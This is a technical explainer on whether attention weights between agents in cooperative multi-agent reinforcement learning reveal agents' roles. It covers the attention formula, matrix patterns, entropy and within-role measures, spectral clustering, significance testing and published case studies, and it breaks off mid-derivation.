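# Reading attention weights between agents as evidence of roles in cooperative multi-agent policies

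## What is an attention weight between agents, and what counts as a role?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, the agents work as a team, such as simulated soldiers fighting a common enemy or robots searching a building. Some of the neural networks that control these teams contain attention layers, which let the computation for one agent draw more on some teammates than on others. An attention layer produces a table of numbers, usually with one row per agent. Researchers often interpret this table as showing who works with whom, even when the team's designers assigned no roles. How far that interpretation holds depends first on what the numbers are and what "role" means.

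### The team and its training

The usual formal model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, described in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). The environment has a true state that no agent sees directly. At each time step, every agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ of part of that state and picks an action $a_i$. The agents' joint action moves the environment to a new state, and the team receives one shared reward. Agent $i$'s policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, sets the probability of each action given $h_i$, the agent's own history of observations and actions. Training adjusts the policies to raise the expected sum of future rewards.

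All agents share the same reward, so a medic and a gunner receive equal amounts and neither is rewarded separately for doing its particular job. Training therefore favours a division of labour only where it raises the team's total reward. Agents use teammates' information because each observes only part of the environment and may need to know what only another can see.

Most cooperative systems use more information during training than when acting, an approach called centralised training with decentralised execution. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic may have access to everything during training. Value-based methods instead give each agent its own estimate $Q_i$ of each action's value, and a mixer combines these estimates into a single team value, $Q_{tot}$.

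Many teams also use parameter sharing, in which all agents run the same network and differ only in their inputs. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) shared one policy network among all agents in *TarMAC*, a system in which agents learn whom to address their messages to, and report that this sped up learning considerably. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) object in *ROMA* that a shared policy has to hold every skill the team needs, and give the example of Adam Smith's pin factory, where making a single pin takes up to eighteen different tasks. Agents that share a policy can still behave differently, because different inputs can produce different outputs. A system can also share only some of its parameters. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, share the attention parameters of their critics across agents but keep a separate policy for each agent.

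### The attention formula

Each agent $j$ enters the attention layer as a vector $x_j$, which might encode its latest observation. Three learned matrices turn these vectors into queries, keys and values:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query belongs to the agent that attends and the key to the agent it attends to. The value carries the information that passes between them. The layer compares query and key by their dot product and divides by the square root of their length $d$, which gives a score. A softmax then turns the scores in a row into positive shares that sum to 1, and those shares are the attention weights. Last, the layer adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

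$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues introduced this standard form for language models in 2017, and *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) still uses it for teams of agents.

In this example with invented numbers, agent 1 has teammates 2, 3 and 4. The vectors have $d = 4$ entries, and agent 1's query is $q_1 = (2, 0, 1, 1)$.

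| Teammate | Key | Dot product with the query | Score (divided by 2) | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. If the teammates' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the layer outputs (0.76, 0.33) as agent 1's summary of its team. Each extra point of score multiplies a weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so modest differences in score can make one teammate appear to dominate the row.

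Some layers let an agent attend to itself. Iqbal and Sha leave the attending agent out of its own row. Das and colleagues include it, and found that this helped, especially when an agent had already reached its goal and only needed to stay there. If agent 1 above also had a score of 2 with itself, its weights would be 0.40 on itself and 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 on its teammates. Its relative preference among teammates would be the same, but the weight on agent 2 would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. Readers therefore cannot compare weights from two systems without knowing whether each system includes self-attention.

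The matrix is also not symmetric. Agent 1 may give agent 2 a weight of 0.67 and receive a weight near zero in return, because the two rows come from different queries and the layer normalizes each row separately. Most layers have several heads, each with its own $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ and therefore its own matrix of weights. Iqbal and Sha concatenate the heads' outputs. The layer recomputes these attention weights at every time step.

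A published matrix is therefore usually a summary of many matrices. For example, the "role-routing matrix" in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026) averages the weights by the roles of the attending and attended agents. Its rows stand for roles rather than individual agents, which is possible only because Hong had named the roles beforehand.

### Where the attention layer sits

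Attention between agents can be part of the actor, a communication channel, the critic or the mixer. The formula is much the same in each, but the weights are used to choose actions only if the layer still runs after training.

*Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) is a clear example of attention in the actor. Each agent's observation becomes one token in a transformer, the attention-based type of network behind language models, and the output for agent $i$ sets that agent's action probabilities. The agents sample their actions separately, but each agent's probabilities can depend on every agent's observations. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) uses a similar actor. Such a policy needs all observations in one place when the agents act, which some applications don't allow. Hong's actor uses a single agent's observation, which already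 contains a token for each ally, and attends over those tokens without any messages passing between agents. Hong's layer also handles allies, enemies and zones in separate groups, so the weights on allies sum to 1 regardless of how much allies matter relative to enemies.

In a communication channel, the weights determine how much each incoming message contributes to what the receiver takes in. In TarMAC, every agent broadcasts a message containing a signature, which serves as the key, and a value. At the next time step, each receiver forms a query from its internal state, uses it to weight the messages, and feeds the weighted sum into its policy, so these weights also affect actions, one step after the broadcast. Other communication systems may use messages differently. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) sorts systems by whether messages enter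 the policy, the value function or both. When messages enter only the value function, the weights affect the choice of action if the agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, but not if the value function is a critic used only to train an actor.

Iqbal and Sha put attention in the critic. To estimate agent $i$'s future reward, the critic attends over the observations and actions of all other agents, while agent $i$'s actor receives only agent $i$'s own observation. In one of their tasks, Rover-Tower, rovers cannot see their surroundings, so each steers by signals from a tower that can. The tower can send five discrete signals. The attention weights that Iqbal and Sha plot for a rover come from its critic, and the rover's policy never computes them.

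Attention in the mixer looks different again. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, form the team's value as

$$Q_{tot} \approx c(s) + \sum_h w_h \sum_i \lambda_{i,h} Q_i$$

where the $\lambda_{i,h}$ are the attention weights of head $h$. The query comes from the global state $s$ and the keys from the features of individual agents, such as their positions. Each head thus yields one row of weights over the team and no agent-by-agent matrix, and Yang and colleagues state plainly that they do not compute attention between pairs of agents. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise takes its query from the global state, which attends to learned representations of the agents' roles. A mixer of this type can show which agents weigh heavily in the team's value at a given moment. It has no entry for who attends to whom.

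The critic and mixing network are normally used only during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the critic is removed or ignored at execution time, and *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that discarding it does not harm the trained actors. Amato makes the same point about the mixing network. The weights in these networks shaped the policies, because the actors learned from the networks' estimates, but they are not used to choose actions. A high weight on teammate $j$ in agent $i$'s critic is some evidence that $j$'s situation helped predict $i$'s reward, but agent $i$ may or may not have learned to respond to $j$.

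### What a role is

A role is a stable part that an agent plays in the team's work, defined by what the agent does. Wang and colleagues similarly define a role as "a comprehensive pattern of behavior, often specialized in some tasks". The definition has to leave out attention weights, because roles defined by the weights could not be used to test whether the weights reveal roles.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) shows how to establish roles from behaviour alone. Seven agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples keep growing only if somebody cleans a river. Three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none and cleaned, and one hardly moved. Maps of where the agents went showed the same split.

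Unequal activity is weaker evidence of a division of labour than work that stops when the partner leaves. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, the same study found that one agent spent about 69% of its choices loading onions, while its partner spent 72% of its own waiting. Each agent still delivered meals when the researchers ran it alone (four and two), so each had learned the entire job. In another layout, which forces the two to cooperate, neither agent delivered any meals alone.

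Researchers partly choose how stable a role must be. In ROMA, roles change during a single battle. They follow the agents' positions at the first step, their remaining health at the eighth, and both at the nineteenth. To keep roles from changing too quickly, Wang and colleagues added a training term that ties each role to the agent's longer-run behaviour. A role in this sense lasts long enough for an observer to recognise it but need not last the whole episode. Averaging an attention matrix over the episode could therefore mix several such phases together.

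Unit type differs from role, although the two often coincide. Iqbal and Sha's treasure-collecting task has six hunters and two banks, and the designers built each type for its job. But in one of ROMA's battles, the agent with the most health moves towards the enemy to draw fire away from injured teammates. Health changes during a fight, so an agent's role can change even though its unit type doesn't.

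An agent's index, its number in the list, is not a role. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* gives the relevant test, permutation equivariance. A policy $f$ is permutation-equivariant if reordering the agents in the input reorders the outputs in the same way, so $f(PX) = P f(X)$ for every reordering $P$. In such a policy, an agent's index has no effect on its output. Two agents with identical inputs therefore get identical action probabilities, since swapping them leaves the input unchanged. If two agents behave differently, the cause must be chance or a difference in their inputs. Without equivariance, the network can learn to treat agent number 3 as the healer because of its index.

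A role label is an input that a designer uses to specify an agent's role to the network. Hong attaches a three-digit code to the agent's own token and to each ally's token, with a 1 in the place for Strike, Vanguard or Support. In the StarCraft task Hong uses, the label is the unit type, which is Marine, Marauder or Medivac. A map can also serve as a label. *Post-Training Policy Replication* assigns each agent a job by giving it a map of the region where it should collect objects.

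### What "without role labels" leaves open

The phrase rules out very little besides inputs of that last kind. Unit features such as health, weapon range or type usually remain in the observation, and in a team of mixed units they may identify each unit's job almost completely. An agent ID may remain too, and a shared network that receives IDs can learn to attach a job to each. It can also learn to attach jobs to starting positions if they are the same in every episode. If the policy has a memory, even identical agents that begin with identical inputs can come to behave differently, because random choices give them different histories.

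Separate parameters can distinguish roles even without labels, which is easy to overlook. The seven Cleanup agents had no role labels, but training produced a distinct adapter (a small set of additional parameters) for each, so the difference between a cleaner and an eater could lie in those parameters. Hong's labelled system also has one policy per role, which assigns roles even before any labels are added. In the condition without labels, Hong set the codes to zero and also moved all agents to a single shared policy, so a comparison with the labelled system can't separate the effects of the two changes.

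Rewards can also assign roles. *Post-Training Policy Replication* rewards an agent only for objects inside its own region, and Hong's grid-world task gives each role its own reward. These rewards are not inputs, so a system could use them and still count as free of role labels.

Learning attention without supervision is different from learning without role labels. Iqbal and Sha stress that no explicit signal trained the rover's critic to attend to the right tower, and Das and colleagues say the same of their message weights. But in Rover-Tower, the designers had still fixed which agents were rovers and which were towers, and had tied each pair's reward to the rover's distance from its goal.

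### From weights to mechanism

One practical reason to read roles from weights is "team identification", the grouping of agents with similar roles or policies. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) lists this among the problems that interpretability methods could help solve. One of its suggestions is to partition the weights of the mixing network, which would group agents by their part in the training-time value estimate.

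Inferring roles from attention weights takes three steps. First, an observer sees a pattern in the weights, such as two blocks of agents that attend mostly within their own block, and concludes that the team has two groups. Second, the observer infers that each group does a different part of the work. Third, the observer infers that the attention layer produces this division of labour, so that altering the weights would disrupt it. Behavioural records like those from Cleanup can test the claim about labour without reference to attention. Testing the claim about mechanism requires an attention layer that runs while the agents act, and an intervention on that layer, because researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a network's output at all. Hong presents the routing pattern as a measurable property of the architecture and does not claim that attention causes the behaviour.

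## What patterns would a division of labour leave in the matrix?

A division of labour can leave different patterns in an attention matrix, depending on whose information each job requires. The table lists five patterns and the hypothesis each suggests. It assumes that the matrix's rows and columns are grouped by role, an order that an observer without role labels would first have to find.

| Pattern | What the matrix looks like | Hypothesis it suggests |
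|---|---|---|
| Blocks within a role | Agents give most of their weight to others with the same role | Agents with the same job coordinate mainly with each other |
| Heavy weights across complementary roles | Agents give most of their weight to agents with a different role | One job depends on information from another |
| One heavy column | Every agent gives most of its weight to the same teammate | One agent leads, needs help or knows something the others need |
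| Strong diagonal | Each agent gives most of its weight to itself | Agents work largely on their own |
| Uniform mixing | All weights are nearly equal | No teammate matters more than another, or the layer has no basis for choosing |

A role can form a block only if at least two agents share it. In Hong's three-agent StarCraft team, each role has a single member, so the role-by-role matrix necessarily has an empty diagonal and all the attention weight is between roles. A block shows only that its members attend to one another. If a team splits into two squads, each with one medic and two gunners, the blocks may match the squads. Reading those blocks as roles would put the two medics in different roles.

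A heavy column can move from one agent to another. Iqbal and Sha give the example of a football defender, who has to watch the nearby attackers and the player with the ball but can mostly ignore the opposing goalkeeper. If every member of a team watches whichever teammate has the ball, the heavy column shifts with each pass. It then shows who has the ball at that moment and may be only weak evidence of any player's stable role.

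A strong diagonal can appear only in layers that include self-attention. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) use a layer with one row for each agent-action pair. They argue that if the weights had collapsed onto the diagonal, their agents would have been acting independently or almost independently, and they report that this did not happen. Even a perfect diagonal would not show whether agents had different roles, because agents working alone can do the same job or different ones.

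Uniform mixing has several possible explanations. Yang and colleagues found nearly equal weights in the mixer for a team of identical marines, and attribute this to the marines' similar roles. In *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025), an agent gave exactly equal weights to all the others at the start of an episode, when it had no connection to any of them. Iqbal and Sha suggest that a critic's weights may be uniform when all agents share a reward, because the critic may not need information from any particular agent to predict it.

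### Why theory does not favour blocks

It is natural to expect agents with the same job to attend to each other, but the attention formula has no such preference. With the query and key matrices combined into a single matrix $B$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top B\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad B = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and training can make $B$ reward similarity or difference. Suppose that two agents have the vector (1, 0), two have the vector (0, 1), and $d = 2$. Consider two possible results of training:

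$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $B_1$ and no self-attention, each agent gives an attention weight of 0.81 to the agent with the same vector and about 0.10 to each of the other two. With $B_2$, it gives 0.06 to the agent with the same vector and 0.47 to each of the other two, even though the agents and their roles are the same.

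Which of these patterns emerges from training depends on whose information is useful. A teammate's information helps an agent if the agent doesn't already have it and it would change the agent's best action. Agents with the same job may stand close together and observe much the same things, in which case they have little to tell each other. *CORD* (2025) describes a construction team of excavators, transporters and assemblers. When hard rock delays the excavators, some transporters should switch to clearing debris, but a transporter that attended only to other transporters would not learn of the delay.

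Hong also predicts attention between roles, based on what the roles mean. The ranged attacker, Strike, should attend mostly to Support, because it benefits most from support. Support should spread its attention more evenly, because it has to keep track of the whole team.

Agents also have good reasons to attend to others with the same job. Two medics that ignore each other may both treat the same soldier. In Iqbal and Sha's treasure-collecting task, hunters have a reason to attend to other hunters because they lose reward when they collide. But they also need to attend to banks, since they have to bring each treasure to the bank of the matching colour. The task alone does not determine whether hunters will give more weight to each other or to banks.

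A team can divide its work without its agents needing to attend to one another in groups. In one of Gupta and colleagues' games, each of six agents receives a private number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the other four do not. If each agent acts only when its own number is above a shared cut-off, the team succeeds in only about 33% of rounds, even with the best cut-off. To do better, an agent has to compare its number with those of all five others. The two agents that act and the four that wait have different jobs in that round, but all six need information from the whole team.

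### Two summary numbers and a four-agent example

Readers often judge a matrix by eye, but two numbers make the comparison more exact. The within-role share is the average weight that agents give to others with the same role:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_{\substack{j \neq i \\ r_j = r_i}} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s role. If every role has $m$ members and the layer excludes self-attention, an agent that attends uniformly gives a share of $(m-1)/(n-1)$ to others in its role, which is the chance level.

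The second number is attention entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its weight:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln(n-1)$, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Iqbal and Sha plot each head's entropy during training against this maximum. Hong mainly measures concentration by the standard deviation of the matrix entries, which a diagonal of zeros can raise on its own.

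Suppose that agents 1 and 2 share one role and agents 3 and 4 share another. Each agent gives 0.8 to its partner in the same role and 0.1 to each of the other two:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The within-role share is 0.8, compared with 1/3 by chance. Each row has an entropy of $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.64$, which is 58% of the maximum, $\ln 3 = 1.10$.

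Now let agents 2, 3 and 4 each give 0.8 to agent 1 and 0.1 to each of the others, while agent 1 gives 1/3 to each of the other three. The rows for agents 2, 3 and 4 contain the same numbers as before in a different order, so their entropy is still 0.58 of the maximum. The weights on same-role partners are 1/3, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which average exactly 1/3. Low entropy shows that agents concentrate their attention, but it cannot identify blocks because it does not depend on which agents receive the weight.

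The next table adds uniform mixing and a case where each agent gives a weight of 0.8 to one partner in the other role (agent 1 with agent 3, agent 2 with agent 4). The last column shows the total weight that the most-attended agent receives.

| Pattern | Within-role share | Mean entropy (share of maximum) | Largest column total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks within a role | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Pairs across roles | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
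| One heavy column | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Uniform mixing | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The within-role share, which is the fraction of attention that agents give to agents in their own role, distinguishes blocks from pairs across roles, even though both patterns have the same entropy. The share is the same for a heavy column and uniform mixing, but the column totals distinguish them.

An agent's attention to itself can distort the within-role share. Suppose each agent gives 0.7 to itself and 0.1 to each of its three teammates. Counting each agent as a member of its own group gives a within-role share of 0.8, as in the block example. If we remove the diagonal and rescale each row to sum to 1, the share is 1/3, because each agent attends equally to its three teammates.

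### What averaging can erase

Averaging many matrices into one can remove the structure researchers are looking for. Four agents can form three different pairings: 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Suppose the team rotates evenly through all three, and each agent always gives 0.8 to its current partner and 0.1 to each of the other two. Over time, agent 1 gives each teammate an average of $(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 1/3$. The same holds for every other agent, so the average matrix is uniform even though the agents had a clear partner at every step.

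Entropy can reveal shifts in attention over time if the researcher calculates it before averaging the matrices. In the rotating team, the average of the entropies is 0.58 of the maximum, while the entropy of the average matrix equals the maximum. The entropy of an average row is never lower than the average entropy of the individual rows, but a large gap between the two indicates that agents concentrate on different teammates at different times.

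Rover-Tower has a similar rotation, because the environment randomly re-pairs rovers and towers every episode. If each rover gave all its weight to its own tower, its row, averaged over many episodes, would have about 0.25 on each of the four towers and zero on the other three rovers. The average would still show that rovers depend on towers, but not which rover works with which tower.

Averaging within phases of an episode avoids some of this loss. *ACORM*, from *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, regularly groups agents by their recent behaviour, and its groups changed during one StarCraft battle. At the first step, the two Marauders formed one group and six of the Marines formed another. By step 12, the Marauders had joined a group of Marines to concentrate fire on the enemy, while two badly injured Marines had separated from them.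 At step 40, both Marauders were dead. Researchers can set phase boundaries at events such as first contact or a death, so that the boundaries do not depend on the weights.

Averaging over attention heads raises the same problem. If each of three heads encodes one of the three pairings, their average is uniform at every step. Gupta and colleagues show both the individual heads and their mean. Some heads have small blocks along the diagonal, where an agent compares its own two possible actions, and others link the same action across agents. These blocks don't represent groups of agents, because the rows stand for actions.

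Looking at one head at a time isn't always enough. Iqbal and Sha found from the attention entropies that each rover in Rover-Tower used a different combination of the four heads. A single head's matrix may therefore have a sharply focused row for one rover and a nearly uniform row for another, even though both rovers have the same role and might look alike across all four heads.

### Finding groups without labels

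The within-role share requires roles to be known. Without them, an observer can look for groups in the weights, starting with a separate average for each head and phase. Most clustering methods expect a symmetric measure of how strongly two items belong together, so the next step is to average the two directions and set the diagonal to zero:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{ji}}{2}, \qquad M_{ii} = 0$$

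*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to the attention between data points in a language model's input. It corrects for early items being unable to attend to later ones, then makes the matrix symmetric. The resulting clusters were more accurate than the groupings the model wrote out before fine-tuning. However, making the matrix symmetric discards the direction of attention, so a heavy column becomes a star of links that does not show whether the central agent attends to the others or they attend to it.

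Spectral clustering then looks for a division that cuts few strong links. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, describe the procedure for a matrix of the statistical dependence between agents' internal states, and the same steps work for $M$. For two groups $P$ and $R$, the method tries to minimise the normalised cut:

$$\text{Ncut}(P,R) = \frac{\text{cut}(P,R)}{\text{vol}(P)} + \frac{\text{cut}(P,R)}{\text{vol}(R)}$$

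The cut is the total weight of the links between the groups, and the volume of a group is the sum of its members' link weights. Dividing the cut by volume makes the method less likely to split off a single weakly connected agent. Checking every division is impractical in large teams, so the method approximates the answer from the matrix $L = I - D^{-1/2} M D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ holds each agent's total link weight on its diagonal. It computes the eigenvector of $L$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, and puts agents with positive entries in one group and agents with negative entries in the other.

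In the block example, $L$ has eigenvalues 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.8, and the Fiedler vector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates agents 1 and 2 from agents 3 and 4. The normalised cut of this division is 0.4, compared with 1.8 for either of the other pairings. Berg and colleagues also divide the average link within groups by the average link between them, which here gives 0.8/0.1 = 8. When this ratio is close to 1, they advise against reading much into the division. In a nearly uniform matrix, many divisions are almost equally good, so small changes in the weights can produce different groups.

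An alternative criterion is modularity, the share of link weight within groups minus the share expected if agents kept their total link weights but formed links at random. The two pairs in the block example have a modularity of $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

Both methods detect agents that attend to each other, who may not share a role. If agents pair across roles, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, clustering finds those pairs as clearly as it found the roles in the block example, and the ratio is again 8. If each agent instead gives 0.47 of its attention to each member of the other role, the correct division has the worst normalised cut of the three possible pairings, at 1.89 against 1.06 for the other two. An observer can recover the roles in that case by grouping agents with similar rows, since agents 1 and 2 both attend to agents 3 and 4. Choosing between these groupings again requires behavioural records.

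The observer must also decide how many groups to look for. In its standard form, *ACORM* requires the number in advance, which the paper lists as a limitation. *HYGMA* (2025) clusters agents by their past states and chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are. It also sets a stability threshold on the proportion of agents that change groups. Berg and colleagues suggest splitting each group again and stopping when the parts become too small, when the ratio falls below a threshold, or when the division changes between time windows or training runs.

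### How much a small team can show

A clustering method will return groups whether or not any exist, as *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) notes, and even groups with high modularity may not be real. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) reports a division with a modularity of 0.391 in a random network with no real groups. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) treats a maximum modularity as significant only if it is clearly larger than the maxima found in random networks of the same size and with the same expected number of links per node. *Community detection in networks* (2016) notes that those random maxima are not normally distributed, so the usual conversion from standard deviations to significance does not apply.

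Another check is to shuffle the group labels. The researcher calculates the within-group share for the proposed grouping, then for every other grouping with the same sizes, and sees how many do at least as well. The number of ways to divide $n$ agents into $k$ unlabelled groups of $m$ is

$$\frac{n!}{(m!)^k \, k!}$$

| Team | Possible groupings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents in two pairs | 3 | 0.33 |
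| Six agents in two triples | 10 | 0.10 |
| Nine agents in three triples | 280 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the proportion of groupings, including the proposed one, that do at least as well as the proposed one. With four agents, even a perfect block pattern matches the true roles by luck one time in three. One matrix from a team of four or six therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Recording more time steps estimates each weight more precisely but doesn't change the number of possible groupings.

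A team of nine could pass the threshold only if the researcher fixed the grouping before looking at the weights. If an algorithm chose the best of the 280 groupings, that grouping would always rank first in the shuffle test, even if the weights were pure noise. For example, with four agents, each weight belongs to exactly one of the three pairings, so the three within-pair shares always add up to 1. Random weights might give shares of 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42. An algorithm that picks the best pairing would report 0.42 against a chance level of 0.33, and its result could never fall below chance.

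Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show the same effect with ordinary data. They drew 100 points from a single distribution, divided them into three clusters and tested whether the clusters had different averages. Across 2,000 such datasets, the standard test reported differences far too often. Reserving half the points for the test did not help, because they still had to assign those points to clusters by their values, which again made the clusters look different.

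Networks allow a better solution, because the same agents can appear in two separate sets of data. Ancell, Witten and Kessler (2025), in *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network*, use one copy of a network to find groups and another to compare the links within and between those groups. When only one network exists, they create the two copies by splitting each link at random in a way that accounts for its noise. Their method assumes that links are independent. Attention weights are not, because each row sums to 1, so a higher weight on one teammate means lower weights on others. But researchers who study trained agents can usually run more episodes. They can find groups in one set of episodes and calculate the within-group share in another, keeping every agent in its original group. This works only if agents keep their roles across episodes.

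New episodes from the same policy test whether a pattern is stable in that policy, but testing whether training tends to produce the pattern requires several training runs. Hong reports a preference between two roles that appeared with three runs and reversed with five. Agent 1 may also take on a different job in each run, so averaging the matrices by agent number across runs could erase the pattern again. It is safer to identify the roles from behaviour in each run and rank the groupings for each run separately. If the behavioural grouping of a four-agent team ranked first in all five independent runs, the chance of that happening by luck would be $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.4%.

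## What have researchers seen in trained teams?

Researchers who publish attention weights usually take them from a single trained network, and often from a few moments of one episode. The position of the attention layer also varies across studies.

### Rovers, towers and treasure hunters

Iqbal and Sha published an early and detailed example, with the attention layer in the critic. Their treasure-collecting task and Rover-Tower each have eight agents and no role labels. However, each agent has its own encoder, a small network that turns the agent's observation and action into a vector before the shared query, key and value matrices act on it. An encoder that processes only one tower's data can mark its output as that tower's, so the attention layer could identify the towers without relying on their behaviour.

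The maximum entropy in Iqbal and Sha's plots is $\ln 7 = 1.95$, because each agent has seven others to attend to. A rover that ignored the other rovers and spread its weight evenly over the four towers would have an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, or 71% of the maximum. Only an entropy below 1.39 shows that a rover prefers some towers to others.

The rovers used different but overlapping combinations of heads, while the agents in the treasure task all used the heads in much the same way. Iqbal and Sha attribute this difference to the rewards, which are separate for each rover-tower pair but mostly shared among the treasure collectors. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in what the agents see and do, so a proper test would change only the reward.

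Iqbal and Sha plotted one rover's attention weights, and the weights matched a known working relationship. The rover's critic gave almost no weight to other rovers and a heavy weight to the tower paired with it. When they paired the rover with a different tower, the heavy weight moved to the new partner, which rules out a fixed preference for one tower's index. The paired agents have different jobs, so the heavy weights connect agents across roles and don't form a block within either role.

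Iqbal and Sha also trained a version of the critic with every attention weight fixed at $1/(N-1)$, which is 1/7 in a team of eight, and ran each version six times. On a third task, Cooperative Navigation, the average reward was −1.74 with learned weights and −1.76 with uniform ones, each with a margin of 0.05. The uniform version was also competitive in the treasure task but did poorly in Rover-Tower. Besides the shared reward, Iqbal and Sha note that each agent's own observation already supports a decent prediction in Cooperative Navigation and the treasure task. A baseline whose agents learn without information about one another also did surprisingly well in the treasure task and failed in Rover-Tower.

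The treasure task has an obvious division of labour between hunters and banks, but the critic did not need selective weights to train the team well. The critic can still treat agents differently when their weights are equal, because each agent's separate encoder shapes the value vector that enters the average. For example, a bank can contribute different information from a hunter even when both have a weight of 1/7.

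*Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same algorithm to agents that set ticket prices. When all the simulated passengers were business travellers, the attention weights stayed uniform. When students were also included, the entropy of the weights fell during training, most clearly for Agent 1. Entropy is calculated at each time step and then averaged, so the uniform result cannot come from agents switching their focus between partners.

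The same study attributes the improved performance mainly to Agent 1 because that agent's entropy fell. But entropy could fall during training without improving prices. A comparison with fixed uniform weights would help to separate these possibilities, and *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) includes one. In that system, each agent attends to individual train services, and the published matrix gives agent $i$'s mean weight on the services that agent $j$ operates. The weight is concentrated on the diagonal, so agents mainly attend to their own services. With uniform weights, the agents learned more slowly. According to the study, another part of the network, which encodes the relations between services and other entities, can partly compensate for the loss of learned weights.

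### Similar weights within ACORM's groups

*ACORM* is closer to the case where roles have no labels, because it learns a representation of each agent's role from its behaviour. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the algorithm with a StarCraft team of ten: two Marauders (agents 0 and 1), seven Marines (agents 2 to 8) and a Medivac (agent 9). The algorithm sorts them into four groups. Its mixer, like Qatten's, produces one row of weights per head, here four rows of ten, rather than an agent-by-agent matrix.

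At step 10 of the battle, the groups were {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 6, 7, 8}, {5} and {9}. In all four heads, agents in the same group had similar weights, and the weights differed clearly between groups. The first group contained two Marauders and two Marines, so the pattern did not simply follow unit type. But two of the four groups had only one member, so similarity within a group could be checked only in the other two.

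ACORM's training already accounts for much of the similarity. A shared network first encodes each agent's past observations and actions as a vector, called an embedding. At intervals, a standard clustering method called K-means divides the agents into four groups according to the distances between their embeddings. A second network then turns each embedding into a role representation $z_i$, and a contrastive loss trains that network to make representations similar within a group and different between groups. For an agent $i$ in group $C$, the loss is

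$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix that defines similarity. The loss is low when agent $i$'s representation is similar to those of its own group and dissimilar to the rest.

The attention layer uses these same representations to form its keys. If the global state produces the query $q$, the ratio of the weights on agents $i$ and $j$ is

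$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot W_K (z_i - z_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

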